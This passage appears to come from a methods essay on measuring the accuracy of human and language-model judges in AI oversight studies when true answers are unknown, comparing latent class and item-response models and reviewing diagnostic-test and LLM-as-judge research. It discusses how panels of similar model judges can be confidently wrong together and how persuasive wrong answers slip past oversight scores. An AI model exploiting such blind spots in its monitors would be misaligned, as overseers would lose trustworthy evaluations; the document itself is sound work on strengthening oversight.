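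Noise also weakens the observed correlation. If half the variance in each panel's measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.29 would appear as 0.145. Even 0.29 would be low, so a researcher who sorted items for model judges by human difficulty would misplace many of them.

A study with both human and model judges should start with two difficulty scales, one from separate people and one from separate models, and merge them only if accuracy follows the same scale for both kinds of judge. A weak correlation between the scales is partly good news, because a person and a language model that struggle with different items make a better pair of judges than two language models that struggle with the same ones. For a panel of two similar models and one human expert, the scale based on models should take priority.

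### A separate scale for the argument

Argument strength needs a separate rating from question difficulty. A hard question tends to lower both sensitivity and specificity, whereas a persuasive argument raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. If we added the two ratings into one score, their effects on sensitivity would partly cancel, and we could miss both effects.

The consultant's identity is a crude measure of difficulty because the same model writes both good and bad arguments. A separate panel could rate how convincing each argument is. The panel should see what the judge will see, with arguments for right and wrong answers mixed and unmarked. Its members should also have about the same level of knowledge as the judge, because an expert will rate an argument as weak after spotting a flaw that the judge would miss.

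In the criminal trials that Spencer analyzed, the strength of the evidence was rated by the same trial judges and juries whose verdicts he was scoring. A jury that has just convicted someone will probably describe the evidence as strong. Ratings from people who took no part in the verdict would avoid this circularity.

### Fitting each stratum

With the strata fixed, the analysis runs as follows:

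1. Count the vote patterns separately in each stratum.
2. Fit the constant-error model to each set of counts, with a separate base rate, sensitivity and specificity for every judge in every stratum.
3. Decide which of the model's two groups is the "correct" one in each stratum.
4. Compare the strata, with an interval for each difference.

Walter and Irwig count $S(2R+1)$ unknowns and $S(2^R-1)$ free frequencies for $R$ judges and $S$ strata. Since $S$ multiplies both, whether there are enough frequencies depends only on the number of judges. With five strata, three judges give 35 of each, which is just enough. Two judges give 25 unknowns but only 15 frequencies. Four judges give 45 unknowns and 75 frequencies, which leaves 30 degrees of freedom for testing the fit.

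Step 3 needs care in the hard strata, because the usual assumption that judges do better than chance may be false for hard questions with persuasive wrong answers. If three similar judges are right on 40% of such items, the model will estimate their accuracy at 60% and fit the votes perfectly. The votes fit equally well if the labels of the two groups are swapped, but items with known answers can show which labels are correct.

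Small strata are also expensive. Suppose the hard stratum contains 200 items, half of them with correct answers, and two judges have a true sensitivity and specificity of 65%, so that $J$ is 0.3. Even if we know in advance that the two judges are alike, all we have to go on is how often they agree. We expect 54.5%, and in a sample of 200 the 95% interval around that figure runs from about 48% to 61%. Agreement $A$ translates into $J$ through

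$$J^2 = 2A-1$$

At the top of the interval, $J$ is 0.48 and accuracy is about 74%. The bottom of the interval is below 50%, the rate at which two guessers would agree, so accuracy could be as low as 50%. With one pair of judges, we therefore can't tell a useful overseer from one that guesses at random. On 200 easy items, where $J$ is 0.9, the same calculation puts accuracy between 93% and 97%.

Adding a third judge known to be just like the others narrows the interval for hard items to roughly 53% to 71%. In practice we don't know that the judges are alike, so we need Pepe and Janes's formula, which divides by the covariance of two judges' votes. With 200 hard items, each covariance has about a 10% chance of being negative through sampling error. In about a quarter of such test sets, at least one of the three covariances is negative, and the formula then usually requires the square root of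 a negative number. If the true answers were known, 200 items would give an interval of about 58% to 72% for a single judge, without any other judges.

### Between one model and many

A single model for all items is biased, and separate models for small strata are very imprecise. One compromise is to make each judge's error rates a smooth function of difficulty. If $x$ is an item's difficulty score, we can write

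$$\log\frac{Se_j(x)}{1-Se_j(x)}=a_j+b_j\,x,\qquad \log\frac{Sp_j(x)}{1-Sp_j(x)}=c_j+d_j\,x$$

The left-hand sides are log odds, so every rate stays between 0 and 1. In the running example, with easy items at $x=0$ and hard ones at $x=1$, $a$ is 2.94 and $b$ is −2.33. The model would predict an accuracy of 86% for an item halfway between them.

With three judges and five levels of difficulty, this regression has 17 unknowns (12 coefficients and 5 base rates) instead of 35, which leaves 18 frequencies for testing whether the model fits. The base rate must be estimated separately at each level because AI systems get fewer hard questions right. With two judges and four levels, there are 12 unknowns and only 12 frequencies. The estimate would then be fragile because it would depend entirely on the true relationship being a straight line.

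*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible version. It gives each test a hidden continuous score for every patient, and the result is positive when the score is above zero. The average score depends on the patient's measured characteristics, with separate coefficients for people with and without the disease. The scores of different tests can also be correlated, which for judges would allow for shared difficulty that the measure has missed. The paper's simulations didn't include any measured characteristics, so they don't show how well the regression part performs.

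Partial pooling is another compromise. It models a judge's accuracy in each stratum as an overall average plus a deviation, and estimates the typical size of the deviations from the data. Each stratum's estimate moves towards the average, and estimates based on little data move most. Suppose a judge averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between strata, and a stratum of 200 items gives an estimate of 65% with a standard error of 6 points. The pooled estimate is about 67%. If the 65% came from only 30 items, with a standard error of 15 points, the pooled estimate would be 72.5%.

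Bermingham, Handel and colleagues (2015), in *Hui and Walter's latent-class model extended to estimate diagnostic test properties*, used partial pooling to evaluate tests for tuberculosis in cattle. They had skin test results for 7,920 cows from 41 outbreaks in Northern Ireland, and slaughterhouse inspection results for 3,090 of those cows. Letting the sensitivity of both the skin test and the inspection vary between outbreaks lowered DIC, a measure of misfit that penalizes complexity, by 94 to 101 points, where a difference of 10 counts as decisive. They kept specificity the same across outbreaks because it was close to 100%.

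Copying this approach for judges would be risky in two ways. First, the hard stratum is often the smallest and the one that matters most, and partial pooling makes the judge look more accurate there. Pooling towards the regression line is safer than pooling towards the overall average, because a hard stratum with little data then moves towards the accuracy expected for hard items. Second, two or three strata provide very little information about how much accuracy typically varies between strata. The result will then depend heavily on the prior for that variation, and researchers should report how it changes under other priors.

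### Why difficulty cannot replace the third judge

A well-known method needs only two judges, and difficulty strata seem to suit it. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests are enough if both are applied to two populations with different base rates. The two populations supply six independent frequencies. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates. Hui and Walter suggested that the populations could be subgroups of a larger one, such as men and women or different age groups.

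Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 people from a sanatorium study. The model estimated base rates of 2.7% in the school group and 71.7% in the sanatorium group. It estimated that the first test missed 3.4% of cases and the second 3.1%, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. This agreement supports the estimates for the sanatorium, but those patients came from the sanatorium study, and the school group contained only about 15 infected people. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the tests worked equally well in both places.

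Easy and hard questions usually have different base rates, which is what the method requires. They also have different error rates, which is what it rules out. Take two similar judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% on easy questions, where 90% of the answers are correct, and 65% on hard ones, where 40% are correct. Each judge accepts 86% of the easy answers and 47% of the hard ones, and both accept 81.25% and 24.25%. If $s$ is the supposedly common sensitivity and $f$ the common rate of accepting wrong answers, the equations are

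$$0.8125=0.86\,(s+f)-sf$$

$$0.2425=0.47\,(s+f)-sf$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $s+f=1.46$, and then $sf=0.444$. The solution is a sensitivity of 103% and a specificity of 57%. The estimated base rates are 72% and 6%, instead of 90% and 40%.

When the equations give an impossible answer, Hui and Walter recommend searching for the best-fitting values between 0 and 1. With equal numbers of easy and hard items, that search returns a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 59%. These estimates make the judges look extremely lenient, even though they are even-handed on both easy and hard questions.

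A sensitivity above 100% at least shows that something is wrong, but milder differences in accuracy between strata produce no such sign. If the judges are 90% accurate on easy questions and 80% accurate on hard ones, with base rates of 80% and 40%, the equations give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 73%. Both figures look plausible but lie outside the true range of 80% to 90%. The model still fits perfectly, because it has as many unknowns as there are frequencies.

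*Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* mentions limited simulations in which unequal accuracy pulled the estimated sensitivity towards its value in the population with more disease. Here the estimate goes past that value. We can see why if we treat difficulty as a third judge that accepts easy items and rejects hard ones. Hui and Walter's two-population model is then the same as the constant-error model with three judges. It assumes that once we know whether an answer is correct, knowing the item's difficulty doesn't help us predict how the other two judges will vote, which is false for any useful difficulty measure.

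The same doubt applies to other convenient ways of splitting the data. Spencer describes an analysis by Gastwirth and Sinclair that used burglary and car theft trials as the two populations, assuming that judges were equally accurate on both kinds of trial and that juries were too. It estimated that judges convicted 0% of defendants who should have been acquitted, with a standard error of 40 percentage points. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) made its two populations by clustering breast tumours on their measured features, which could easily separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. One estimated error rate for a random forest classifier was 0.31, when the true rate was 0.21, while the other estimates were within about 0.03 of the true rates.

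Hui and Walter's method can still work within a difficulty stratum. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* recommends a similar approach for a trial of a tuberculosis test that may perform differently in vaccinated and unvaccinated cattle. It proposes dividing the trial population into subpopulations with different disease prevalence, so that researchers can estimate accuracy separately for vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. Assuming equal accuracy would appear to halve the number of samples needed, from about 80,000 to 40,000, but if the assumption were wrong, the reduction would be spurious and the estimates for vaccinated and unvaccinated animals would be biased in opposite directions.

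For two-choice questions, a researcher could randomly split each difficulty stratum in half. The judges would see the answer the expert chose in the first half and the answer the expert rejected in the second. If the expert is right on 80% of hard questions, the base rate of correct answers is 80% in the first half and 20% in the second, while the questions in both halves are equally hard. This design uses the expert as the third judge again, so within each stratum the expert's mistakes must still be unrelated to those of the other two.

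## Fitting a model in which difficulty is continuous

Stratifying treats all items in a group as equally hard, and each added stratum leaves fewer items per group. An item-response model instead gives each item its own place on a continuous scale of difficulty. Psychologists developed these models for exams, to separate students' ability from the difficulty of the questions. In an oversight study, the judge takes the student's place and is right when accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one.

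### With an answer key

The Rasch model has one number for each judge and one for each item. If $\alpha_j$ is the ability of judge $j$ and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$, then

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ is right on item } i)=\sigma(\alpha_j-\delta_i),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A judge whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right half the time. A judge whose ability is one point higher than the difficulty is right 73% of the time, and one whose ability is three points higher is right 95% of the time. If a judge is right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones, the hard items are 2.3 points more difficult. Only differences matter, so researchers usually fix the average at zero.

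The model can compare judges who saw different items. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of their items, but the second judge's items are harder. If both also judged some items in common, the model uses those to place all the items on one difficulty scale and gives the second judge a higher ability estimate.

A two-parameter model adds a discrimination $\lambda_i$, which describes how sharply an item separates good judges from poor ones:

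$$P(\text{right})=\sigma\big(\lambda_i(\alpha_j-\delta_i)\big)$$

Suppose two judges have abilities of 0 and 2, and an item has a difficulty of 1. If $\lambda_i$ is 3, the judges are right 5% and 95% of the time. If $\lambda_i$ is 0.2, they are right 45% and 55% of the time, and we learn almost nothing from the item about which judge is better. A negative $\lambda_i$ means that better judges do worse on the item. Exam setters take that as a hint that the answer key may be wrong, and here it could help identify expert labels that need rechecking.

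### Taking the key away

Without a key we see only who accepted and who rejected. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that judge $j$ is right on item $i$, the probability of the votes on that item is

$$\pi\prod_{j}p_{ij}^{\,v_j}(1-p_{ij})^{1-v_j}+(1-\pi)\prod_{j}(1-p_{ij})^{v_j}p_{ij}^{\,1-v_j}$$

where π is again the base rate and $v_j$ is 1 for an acceptance. This is the constant-error model with a separate accuracy for each item, except that a judge is equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones.

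William Batchelder and Kimball Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, wanted to score people on questions whose answers the researcher did not know, such as an anthropologist's questions about another culture. In their model, judge $j$ knows the answer with probability $D_j$ and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability $g_j$. This gives

$$Se_j=D_j+(1-D_j)\,g_j,\qquad Sp_j=D_j+(1-D_j)(1-g_j)$$

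Sensitivity plus specificity minus one equals $D_j$, so the model's measure of competence is Youden's J. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% knows the answer 60% of the time and guesses evenly on the rest. In this form, the model is the constant-error model in different notation. Later versions use the Rasch formula to let $D$ fall as items get harder. Even then, a judge can do no worse than guess, so J is never negative on any item.

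An analyst could instead use the Rasch formula for $p_{ij}$ itself, which allows a judge to be wrong more often than right. Without a key, however, the votes can then be ambiguous. Suppose several judges with an ability of 1 all accept an answer. The answer may be correct and easy to recognize, with a difficulty of −1, so that each judge accepts it with probability 88%. Or it may be wrong and very misleading, with a difficulty of 3, so that each judge is right only 12% of the time and again accepts it with probability 88%. The votes fit both explanations equally well. If the analyst assumes that difficulties follow a standard normal distribution, a difficulty of −1 is about 55 times as likely as one of 3, and the analyst will favor the first explanation solely because of this assumption.

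Including judges of different ability would help distinguish an easy item with a correct answer from a misleading item with a wrong one. Better judges are the most likely to accept the correct answer and the least likely to accept the wrong one. The votes can therefore be used to detect a misleading item if strong judges resist it, but an item that fools the whole panel to the same extent looks like an easy item with a correct answer.

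### GLAD and misleading items

GLAD is a well-known model of this kind. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Whose Vote Should Count More* for combining image labels from people of unknown skill. In the notation used here it is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\lambda_i\,\alpha_j),\qquad \lambda_i>0$$

This is the two-parameter model with every $\delta_i$ set to zero. A large $\lambda_i$ marks an easy item, on which a competent judge is almost always right. As $\lambda_i$ shrinks towards zero, every judge's accuracy approaches 50%.

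GLAD and the Rasch model make different predictions for weak judges on hard items. Suppose a strong judge is right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones, and a weak judge is right on 81% of the easy ones. Under GLAD, the weak judge's log odds are about half the strong judge's on every item, which gives about 58% on the hard ones. Under the Rasch model, they are lower than the strong judge's by the same amount on every item, which gives about 30%. In an oversight study, GLAD would therefore imply that the weak judge adds a little information on hard items, while the Rasch model would imply that the judge is regularly fooled by them.

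Since $\lambda_i$ is positive, GLAD can't put a judge with positive ability below 50% on any item. It therefore has no way to represent a wrong answer that competent judges usually accept. Suppose ten equally able judges vote and the base rate is 50%. Under GLAD, the odds that the answer is correct are

$$e^{\lambda_i\alpha\,(\text{acceptances}-\text{rejections})}$$

so the larger side always wins, and difficulty changes only how sure the model is. If seven of the ten accept an item on which GLAD puts their accuracy at 65%, the odds are 12 to 1 that the answer is correct. Should the item be a trap that fools 70% of judges, the model will be 92% confident of the wrong conclusion.

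Dropping the restriction doesn't solve the problem, because GLAD needs it to work without an answer key. Without it, changing the sign of $\lambda_i$ and swapping "correct" for "wrong" would leave the probability of every vote on that item the same, so with a base rate of 50% the votes could no longer provide any information about the truth.

The model also needs a reasonably large panel to estimate how much difficulty varies. In the earlier example with 1,600 items, three similar judges who are right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones produce the same votes as three who are right on 83.5% of all items. GLAD can fit either case, and which one it estimates depends on what the analyst assumed about the $\lambda_i$. A fourth similar judge would begin to separate the two cases, because the panel would split two against two on about 259 of the 1,600 items if difficulty varies, compared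 with about 182 if every judge has a constant accuracy of 83.5%.

### Treating difficulty as random

Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996) approached the problem differently in *Random Effects Models in Latent Class Analysis for Evaluating Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*. Their latent trait model doesn't try to pin down the difficulty of each item. It treats difficulty as a random draw $u$ from a standard bell curve and averages over the possible values:

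$$Se_j(u)=\Phi(a_j+b_j\,u),\qquad Sp_j(u)=\Phi(c_j+d_j\,u)$$

Here Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $x$, and like σ it turns any number into a probability. The formulas closely resemble the earlier regression, but an unobserved $u$ replaces the measured difficulty score. If $b_j$ and $d_j$ are zero for every judge, the model reduces to the constant-error model.

Take a judge with a sensitivity of Φ(1.5 + u). It is 69% at $u=-1$, 93% at $u=0$ and 99% at $u=1$. The average over all correct answers has a simple formula:

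$$\overline{Se_j}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_j}{\sqrt{1+b_j^2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5}{\sqrt2}\right)=85.6\%$$

The average is well below the 93% for a typical item because hard items lower it more than easy items raise it. About 7% of correct answers have a $u$ below −1.5, where this judge is more likely to reject than accept. The model can therefore represent misleading items, unlike GLAD.

Software and papers differ on which of these two figures they report. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, estimate accuracy for the median case ($u=0$). In their simulations, which use σ instead of Φ, a median sensitivity of 65% corresponds to an average of about 63%, and a median specificity of 90% to an average of about 87%. A study of judges should report the average, because that is the share of correct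 answers a judge will accept in a test set.

In *randomLCA*, Beath (2017) reanalysed the data that Qu, Tan and Kutner had used, in which five dentists looked for tooth decay on 3,869 X-rays. All five saw decay in 100 cases. The constant-error model predicts 58 such cases, and the latent trait model predicts 102. Under the latent trait model, the dentists' sensitivities range from 40% to 86% and their specificities from 67% to 98%. The dentist with the highest sensitivity had the lowest specificity, and Beath concludes that the dentists differed mainly in how much evidence they required before calling a tooth decayed.

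Beath also fitted a model that doesn't divide teeth into decayed and healthy. Each tooth has a position on one continuous scale and each dentist has a threshold, as in a two-parameter item-response model. This model scored 14,938 on BIC, a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters, so lower is better. The two-class latent trait model scored 14,945 and the constant-error model 15,022. By this measure, a model in which decay is a matter of degree describes the votes slightly better. Qu, Tan and Kutner kept two classes because they assumed that a tooth either has decay or doesn't.

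The answers that judges assess are usually either correct or wrong, but the judges' votes may still follow one continuous scale, such as how plausible each answer sounds. If a latent trait model then divides the answers into two classes, those classes may not match the correct and wrong answers.

The bell curve assumption is also hard to check. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) describes a rival model in which every test always classifies certain cases correctly and can make mistakes on the rest. According to earlier statistical work that the paper summarizes, researchers can rarely tell the two models apart with ten or fewer tests, even though the models can give substantially different estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

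The model also needs more judges than the constant-error model. Beath gives four as the minimum once a random effect is included. Four are enough if all judges share one value of $b$, because the model then has 10 unknowns and the data provide 15 free frequencies. If each judge has a separate $b_j$ and $d_j$, the model has 17 unknowns with four judges, so a fifth is needed. A study with one human judge, one model judge and one expert label per item can't fit any of these versions without strong prior assumptions.

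### Difficulty or leniency

When $b_j$ and $d_j$ have the same sign, $u$ measures how easy an item is, because sensitivity and specificity rise and fall together. When they have opposite signs, $u$ measures leniency, which a persuasive argument increases. The two cases need different remedies, and we can't tell them apart from votes alone.

To see why, write out the probability of a pattern of votes. With φ for the height of the bell curve, it is

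$$\pi\int\prod_j Se_j(u)^{v_j}\big(1-Se_j(u)\big)^{1-v_j}\varphi(u)\,du+(1-\pi)\int\prod_j \big(1-Sp_j(u)\big)^{v_j}Sp_j(u)^{1-v_j}\varphi(u)\,du$$

The first integral covers correct answers and involves only the $b_j$, while the second covers wrong answers and involves only the $d_j$. Replacing $u$ by $-u$ in the second integral changes the sign of every $d_j$ but leaves the integral's value the same, because the bell curve is symmetric. This turns a model of difficulty into a model of leniency with exactly the same likelihood.

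The table continues the example of a judge whose sensitivity is Φ(1.5 + u). Its specificity is Φ(1.5 + u) if $u$ measures ease and Φ(1.5 − u) if $u$ measures leniency.

| $u$ | Sensitivity | Specificity, ease | Specificity, leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 69% | 69% | 99% |
| 0 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 69% |
| Average | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

Both readings give the same averages, so the ambiguity doesn't affect a score for the same mix of items, but it matters when the mix changes. Suppose a new test set has an average $u$ one point lower. Sensitivity falls to 64% on either reading. If $u$ measures ease, specificity also falls to 64%, and J drops from 0.71 to 0.28. If $u$ measures leniency, specificity rises to 96%, and J drops only to 0.60.

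Knowing which answers are correct wouldn't settle the question by itself, because each item is either correct or wrong, and so we never observe how the same $u$ affects both error rates. We need something that connects the two classes. This could be a difficulty score from outside the panel, if we can see whether both error rates rise with it. The panel could also judge both the correct and the wrong answer to each question, provided that the same $u$ applies to both.

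Published models handle the sign differently, often without comment. Beath notes that analysts generally set the effect of $u$ on a positive result equal in both classes, so the model describes leniency. In the dentists' case, a high $u$ makes a tooth look decayed whether or not it is. Keddie and colleagues give infected and uninfected people separate random effects, so their model does not specify how the two effects are related. GLAD can model only difficulty.

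Comparing models by performance doesn't resolve this either. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun et al., 2018) compared six models of human labelling, some with item difficulty and some without, on four data sets. Its criteria included agreement with known labels and accuracy in predicting new annotations, which are reasonable tests of whether difficulty is worth modelling. But two latent trait models that differ only in the sign of the $d_j$ would tie on both criteria, because both models assign the same probability to each answer being correct and to each new vote.

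### One shared trait or separate correlations

A latent trait model assumes that a single quantity explains all the dependence between judges. The multivariate probit model, the one with a hidden score for each judge and item, drops this assumption and allows any valid set of correlations between the scores within each truth class. In the latent trait model the correlation between judges $j$ and $k$ on correct answers has to be

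$$\frac{b_j\,b_k}{\sqrt{(1+b_j^2)(1+b_k^2)}}$$

and the formula for wrong answers has $d$ in place of $b$.

The latent trait model can't describe a panel with two copies of one language model and two copies of another if the correlation is 0.6 within each pair and zero between pairs. The correlation within pairs requires all four $b_j$ to be well away from zero, but the formula then gives sizeable correlations between the pairs too.

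Cerullo and colleagues compared the two models in simulations with five tests, a base rate of 20%, and either 300 or 3,000 patients. They varied the true sensitivities and the pattern of dependence, and tried three sets of priors for the latent trait model and six for the multivariate probit. The table shows results for 3,000 patients. Each figure is the typical error in sensitivity plus the typical error in specificity, in percentage points. Ranges show how the results varied across the sets of priors.

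| True dependence | True sensitivities | Constant-error | Latent trait | Multivariate probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55–70% | 2.9 | 3.3–3.8 | 3.7–5.3 |
| One shared trait | 55–70% | 12.4 | 5.6–7.2 | 5.9–6.8 |
| One shared trait | 86–93% | 5.8 | 4.3–6.0 | 3.3–5.0 |
| Irregular correlations | 55–70% | 9.3 | 13.3–13.7 | 4.2–6.1 |
| Irregular correlations | 86–93% | 5.6 | 10.3–14.5 | 3.5–5.2 |

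When the correlations were irregular, the latent trait model did worse than a model that assumed no dependence, and more data increased its error. With sensitivities of 55–70%, the error rose from 11.1–12.4 points with 300 patients to more than 13 points with 3,000. With 3,000 patients, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 53% to 69% of the time.

Cerullo and colleagues attribute this to the double role of the $b_j$. The model has to reproduce ten correlations with these five numbers, which also enter the formula for average accuracy. Values that roughly match the correlations can therefore distort the sensitivities. The multivariate probit has a separate parameter for each test's average accuracy. The constant-error model did fairly well when sensitivities were high, because most patients with the disease then tested positive on every test and the correlations explained less of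 the results.

The multivariate probit generated the irregular data, which gave it an advantage in the last two rows. The third row is more informative because the multivariate probit with its best prior had the smaller error even though the data came from a latent trait model. All the models also received a helpful prior for the first test, centred near its true accuracy.

The multivariate probit is the safer choice if the panel includes both people and related language models, since irregular correlations are then likely. But it has many parameters. With five judges, the model has 31 unknowns (five sensitivities, five specificities, a base rate, and ten correlations in each truth class), and the data provide 31 free frequencies. That leaves no degrees of freedom for testing the fit, and the estimates will depend heavily on the priors. With four judges, there are 21 unknowns and only 15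 free frequencies.

Cerullo and colleagues criticize two earlier simulation studies of the latent trait model. Keddie and colleagues found that ignoring dependence biases the estimates, and they recommended allowing for it even when researchers are unsure that it exists, because the more general model lost little precision. Cerullo and colleagues object that this was already known, that the model's setup led to poor convergence, and that Keddie and colleagues did not justify their prior, which implies a correlation with a median of 0.23 and a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.82.

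Their own results also cast some doubt on the recommendation. In the smaller sample, of 300 patients, the latent trait model had an error of 11.6 to 13.1 points when the tests were independent, compared with 8.8 for the constant-error model. Allowing for dependence that didn't exist increased the error, at least with this model. The multivariate probit with its best priors matched the constant-error model.

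Cerullo and colleagues make a more serious criticism of Koukounari and colleagues, whose published formula gives each person one value of $u$ that all the tests share. They inspected the code and report that it drew a separate value for each test. If so, the draws for different tests are unrelated, and averaging over them gives each test a fixed rate of Φ(a/√(1+b²)). The latent trait model is then equivalent to the constant-error model, and its results don't show how a model with a shared trait performs. The objection doesn't affect Koukounari and colleagues' results for the constant-error model.

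Anyone fitting such a model to judges can guard against this mistake by simulating votes with a known shared difficulty and checking that the program recovers it.

### What studies of model judges have estimated

Three studies from 2026 apply item-response models to language models acting as judges. The formulas look alike, but the unobserved quantity differs.

In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), Cong, Hahn and colleagues had 17 open-weight LLMs grade students' short answers to science questions from two collections, SciEntsBank and Beetle. Each LLM chose one of five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" or "partially correct but incomplete", and the researchers counted a grade as right if it matched the expert's label. They fitted a Rasch model with an extra term for how well each LLM handled each question. Because the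 study treats the expert's label as the truth, the Rasch model estimates only ability and difficulty, not a latent true label.

The estimates of ability were very stable. When the researchers randomly split the student answers into halves and fitted each half separately, the two sets of abilities correlated above 0.99. The estimates of difficulty were less certain, correlating at 0.79 when the researchers split the 17 graders into halves instead. This difference is expected, because the model estimated each grader's ability from thousands of answers but each answer's difficulty from at most 17 grades.

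The researchers then sorted the answers into five groups by estimated difficulty. On the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank, Gemma-3-12B was right 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B was right 2.1% of the time. Picking one of the five labels at random would be right 20% of the time. On the hardest fifth of Beetle, the best-performing model, OpenChat-3.5, was right 12.9% of the time.

Some of that drop comes from the method, because the same grades were used both to decide which answers were hard and to measure accuracy on them. If all answers were equally hard and each of 17 graders was right half the time, the fifth of answers with the fewest correct grades would still show an accuracy of only about a third. Chance can't explain figures as low as 2%, but wrong expert labels might contribute, since an answer that every model graded correctly and the expert graded incorrectly would land in the hardest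 group.

On hard answers, the models also more often chose "partially correct but incomplete", whatever the expert had said. They seem to choose this middle label when unsure, so they make the same mistakes. A latent class model fitted without the expert's labels could treat this agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a version for ratings on a scale. If $q_i$ is the latent quality of the item and $p$ stands for one wording of the judge's instructions, then

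$$P(\text{rating}\geq k)=\sigma\big(\lambda_p(q_i-\tau_{pk})\big)$$

where the thresholds $\tau_{pk}$ mark the quality at which the judge moves from one rating to the next. The latent quantity here is quality as seen through one judge's ratings. The researchers applied the model to seven language models and changed the instructions in small ways, by adding typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. They ask first whether the judge measures consistently. One of their two tests is that at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality should reflect differences between items instead of uncertainty in the estimates.

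A judge that always mistakes fluent writing for sound reasoning could easily pass that test. Choi and colleagues therefore add a second stage, which compares the judge's estimates of quality with estimates from human ratings. But their measures compare only the spread and overall distribution of the two sets of estimates. The two distributions could be nearly identical even if the judge ranked the items in the opposite order to people. Checking whether a judge recognizes good answers also requires comparing the estimates item by item.

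Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate how far to trust a panel's majority verdict on a single item. Their panels of 5 to 17 language models chose between two options, A and B. The core of their model is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\lambda_j\,q_i+m_j$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives to option A, $m_j$ is the judge's general leaning towards A, and $q_i$ is the panel's underlying preference on item $i$. Further terms allow for changes in the conditions, such as swapping the order of the options. Ba and colleagues are explicit that $q_i$ represents the panel's consensus and not which option is correct. It is close in spirit to the version of the dentists' model without two classes.

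From the fitted model they calculate three warning signs for each item. The first is how close the panel's preference is to an even split. The second is high when a judge is unsure or departs from what the other judges' responses would predict. The third is how much the preferences shift when the conditions change. Each becomes a percentile $z$ relative to other items, and the risk score is

$$1-\sqrt[3]{(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)}$$

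An item at the 90th percentile on one sign and the 50th on the other two gets a score of 0.71. The researchers used known answers only to check the result.

They tested the score on five benchmarks. The table compares the majority's error rate on all test items with its error rate on the half that the score rated safest. The last column gives the lowest error rate that any of four simpler uncertainty measures achieved on the half it rated safest.

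| Benchmark | All items | Safest half, risk score | Safest half, best simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

The score beat the simpler measures on all five benchmarks, though mostly by small margins. LLMEval² had only 40 test items per trial, so the score's one-point advantage there could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit comes from setting aside items on which the panel's judgments are visibly uncertain, which the simpler measures also do.

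The errors that remain in the safest half are more worrying for oversight. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can identify the response that follows the instructions, the majority was still wrong on nearly a quarter of these items. Ba and colleagues note that the first warning sign stays low when the judges are confidently wrong together. The third can catch some of those cases if the shared mistake depends on something like the order of the options. If every judge were confident in the same wrong answer under every condition, the item would still get a low risk score.

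## Using known answers to anchor and test the model

A panel that is unanimously wrong can produce the same votes as a panel that is unanimously right. More generally, several models may fit the same votes equally well but imply different accuracies for the judges. To choose between them, researchers need anchor items, whose true answers they know independently of the judges and of the labels being scored.

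### What a fourth judge reveals

With three judges, the constant-error model fits the running example exactly, so the votes can't expose its mistake. A fourth judge gives the votes a chance to do so. Suppose four similar judges are right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. They will be unanimous on

$$\tfrac12\,(0.95^4+0.05^4)+\tfrac12\,(0.65^4+0.35^4)=50.4\%$$

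of the items. A constant-error model matched to their pairwise agreement gives each judge an accuracy of 83.5% and predicts 48.8%. The standard error of a percentage near 50 is about $50/\sqrt n$ points, so the gap of 1.6 points exceeds two standard errors only with about 3,800 items.

Even splits reveal the problem with far fewer items. The true rate of two-against-two splits is 16.2%, but the model predicts 11.3%, and about 170 items are enough for that gap to exceed two standard errors. A general goodness-of-fit test is less sensitive to this fault because it compares the observed and predicted frequencies of all sixteen vote patterns. It would reject the constant-error model a little over a third of the time with 200 items, and 80% of the time with about 480.

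Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, ran simulations based on three real data sets. At the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies, fit tests lacked the power to detect dependence large enough to matter. Tests that rely on large-sample theory were also unreliable when many vote patterns occurred rarely or never. A parametric bootstrap worked better. In this method, the researcher simulates many data sets from the fitted model, measures the misfit in each, and counts how often it is at least as large as the misfit in the real data.

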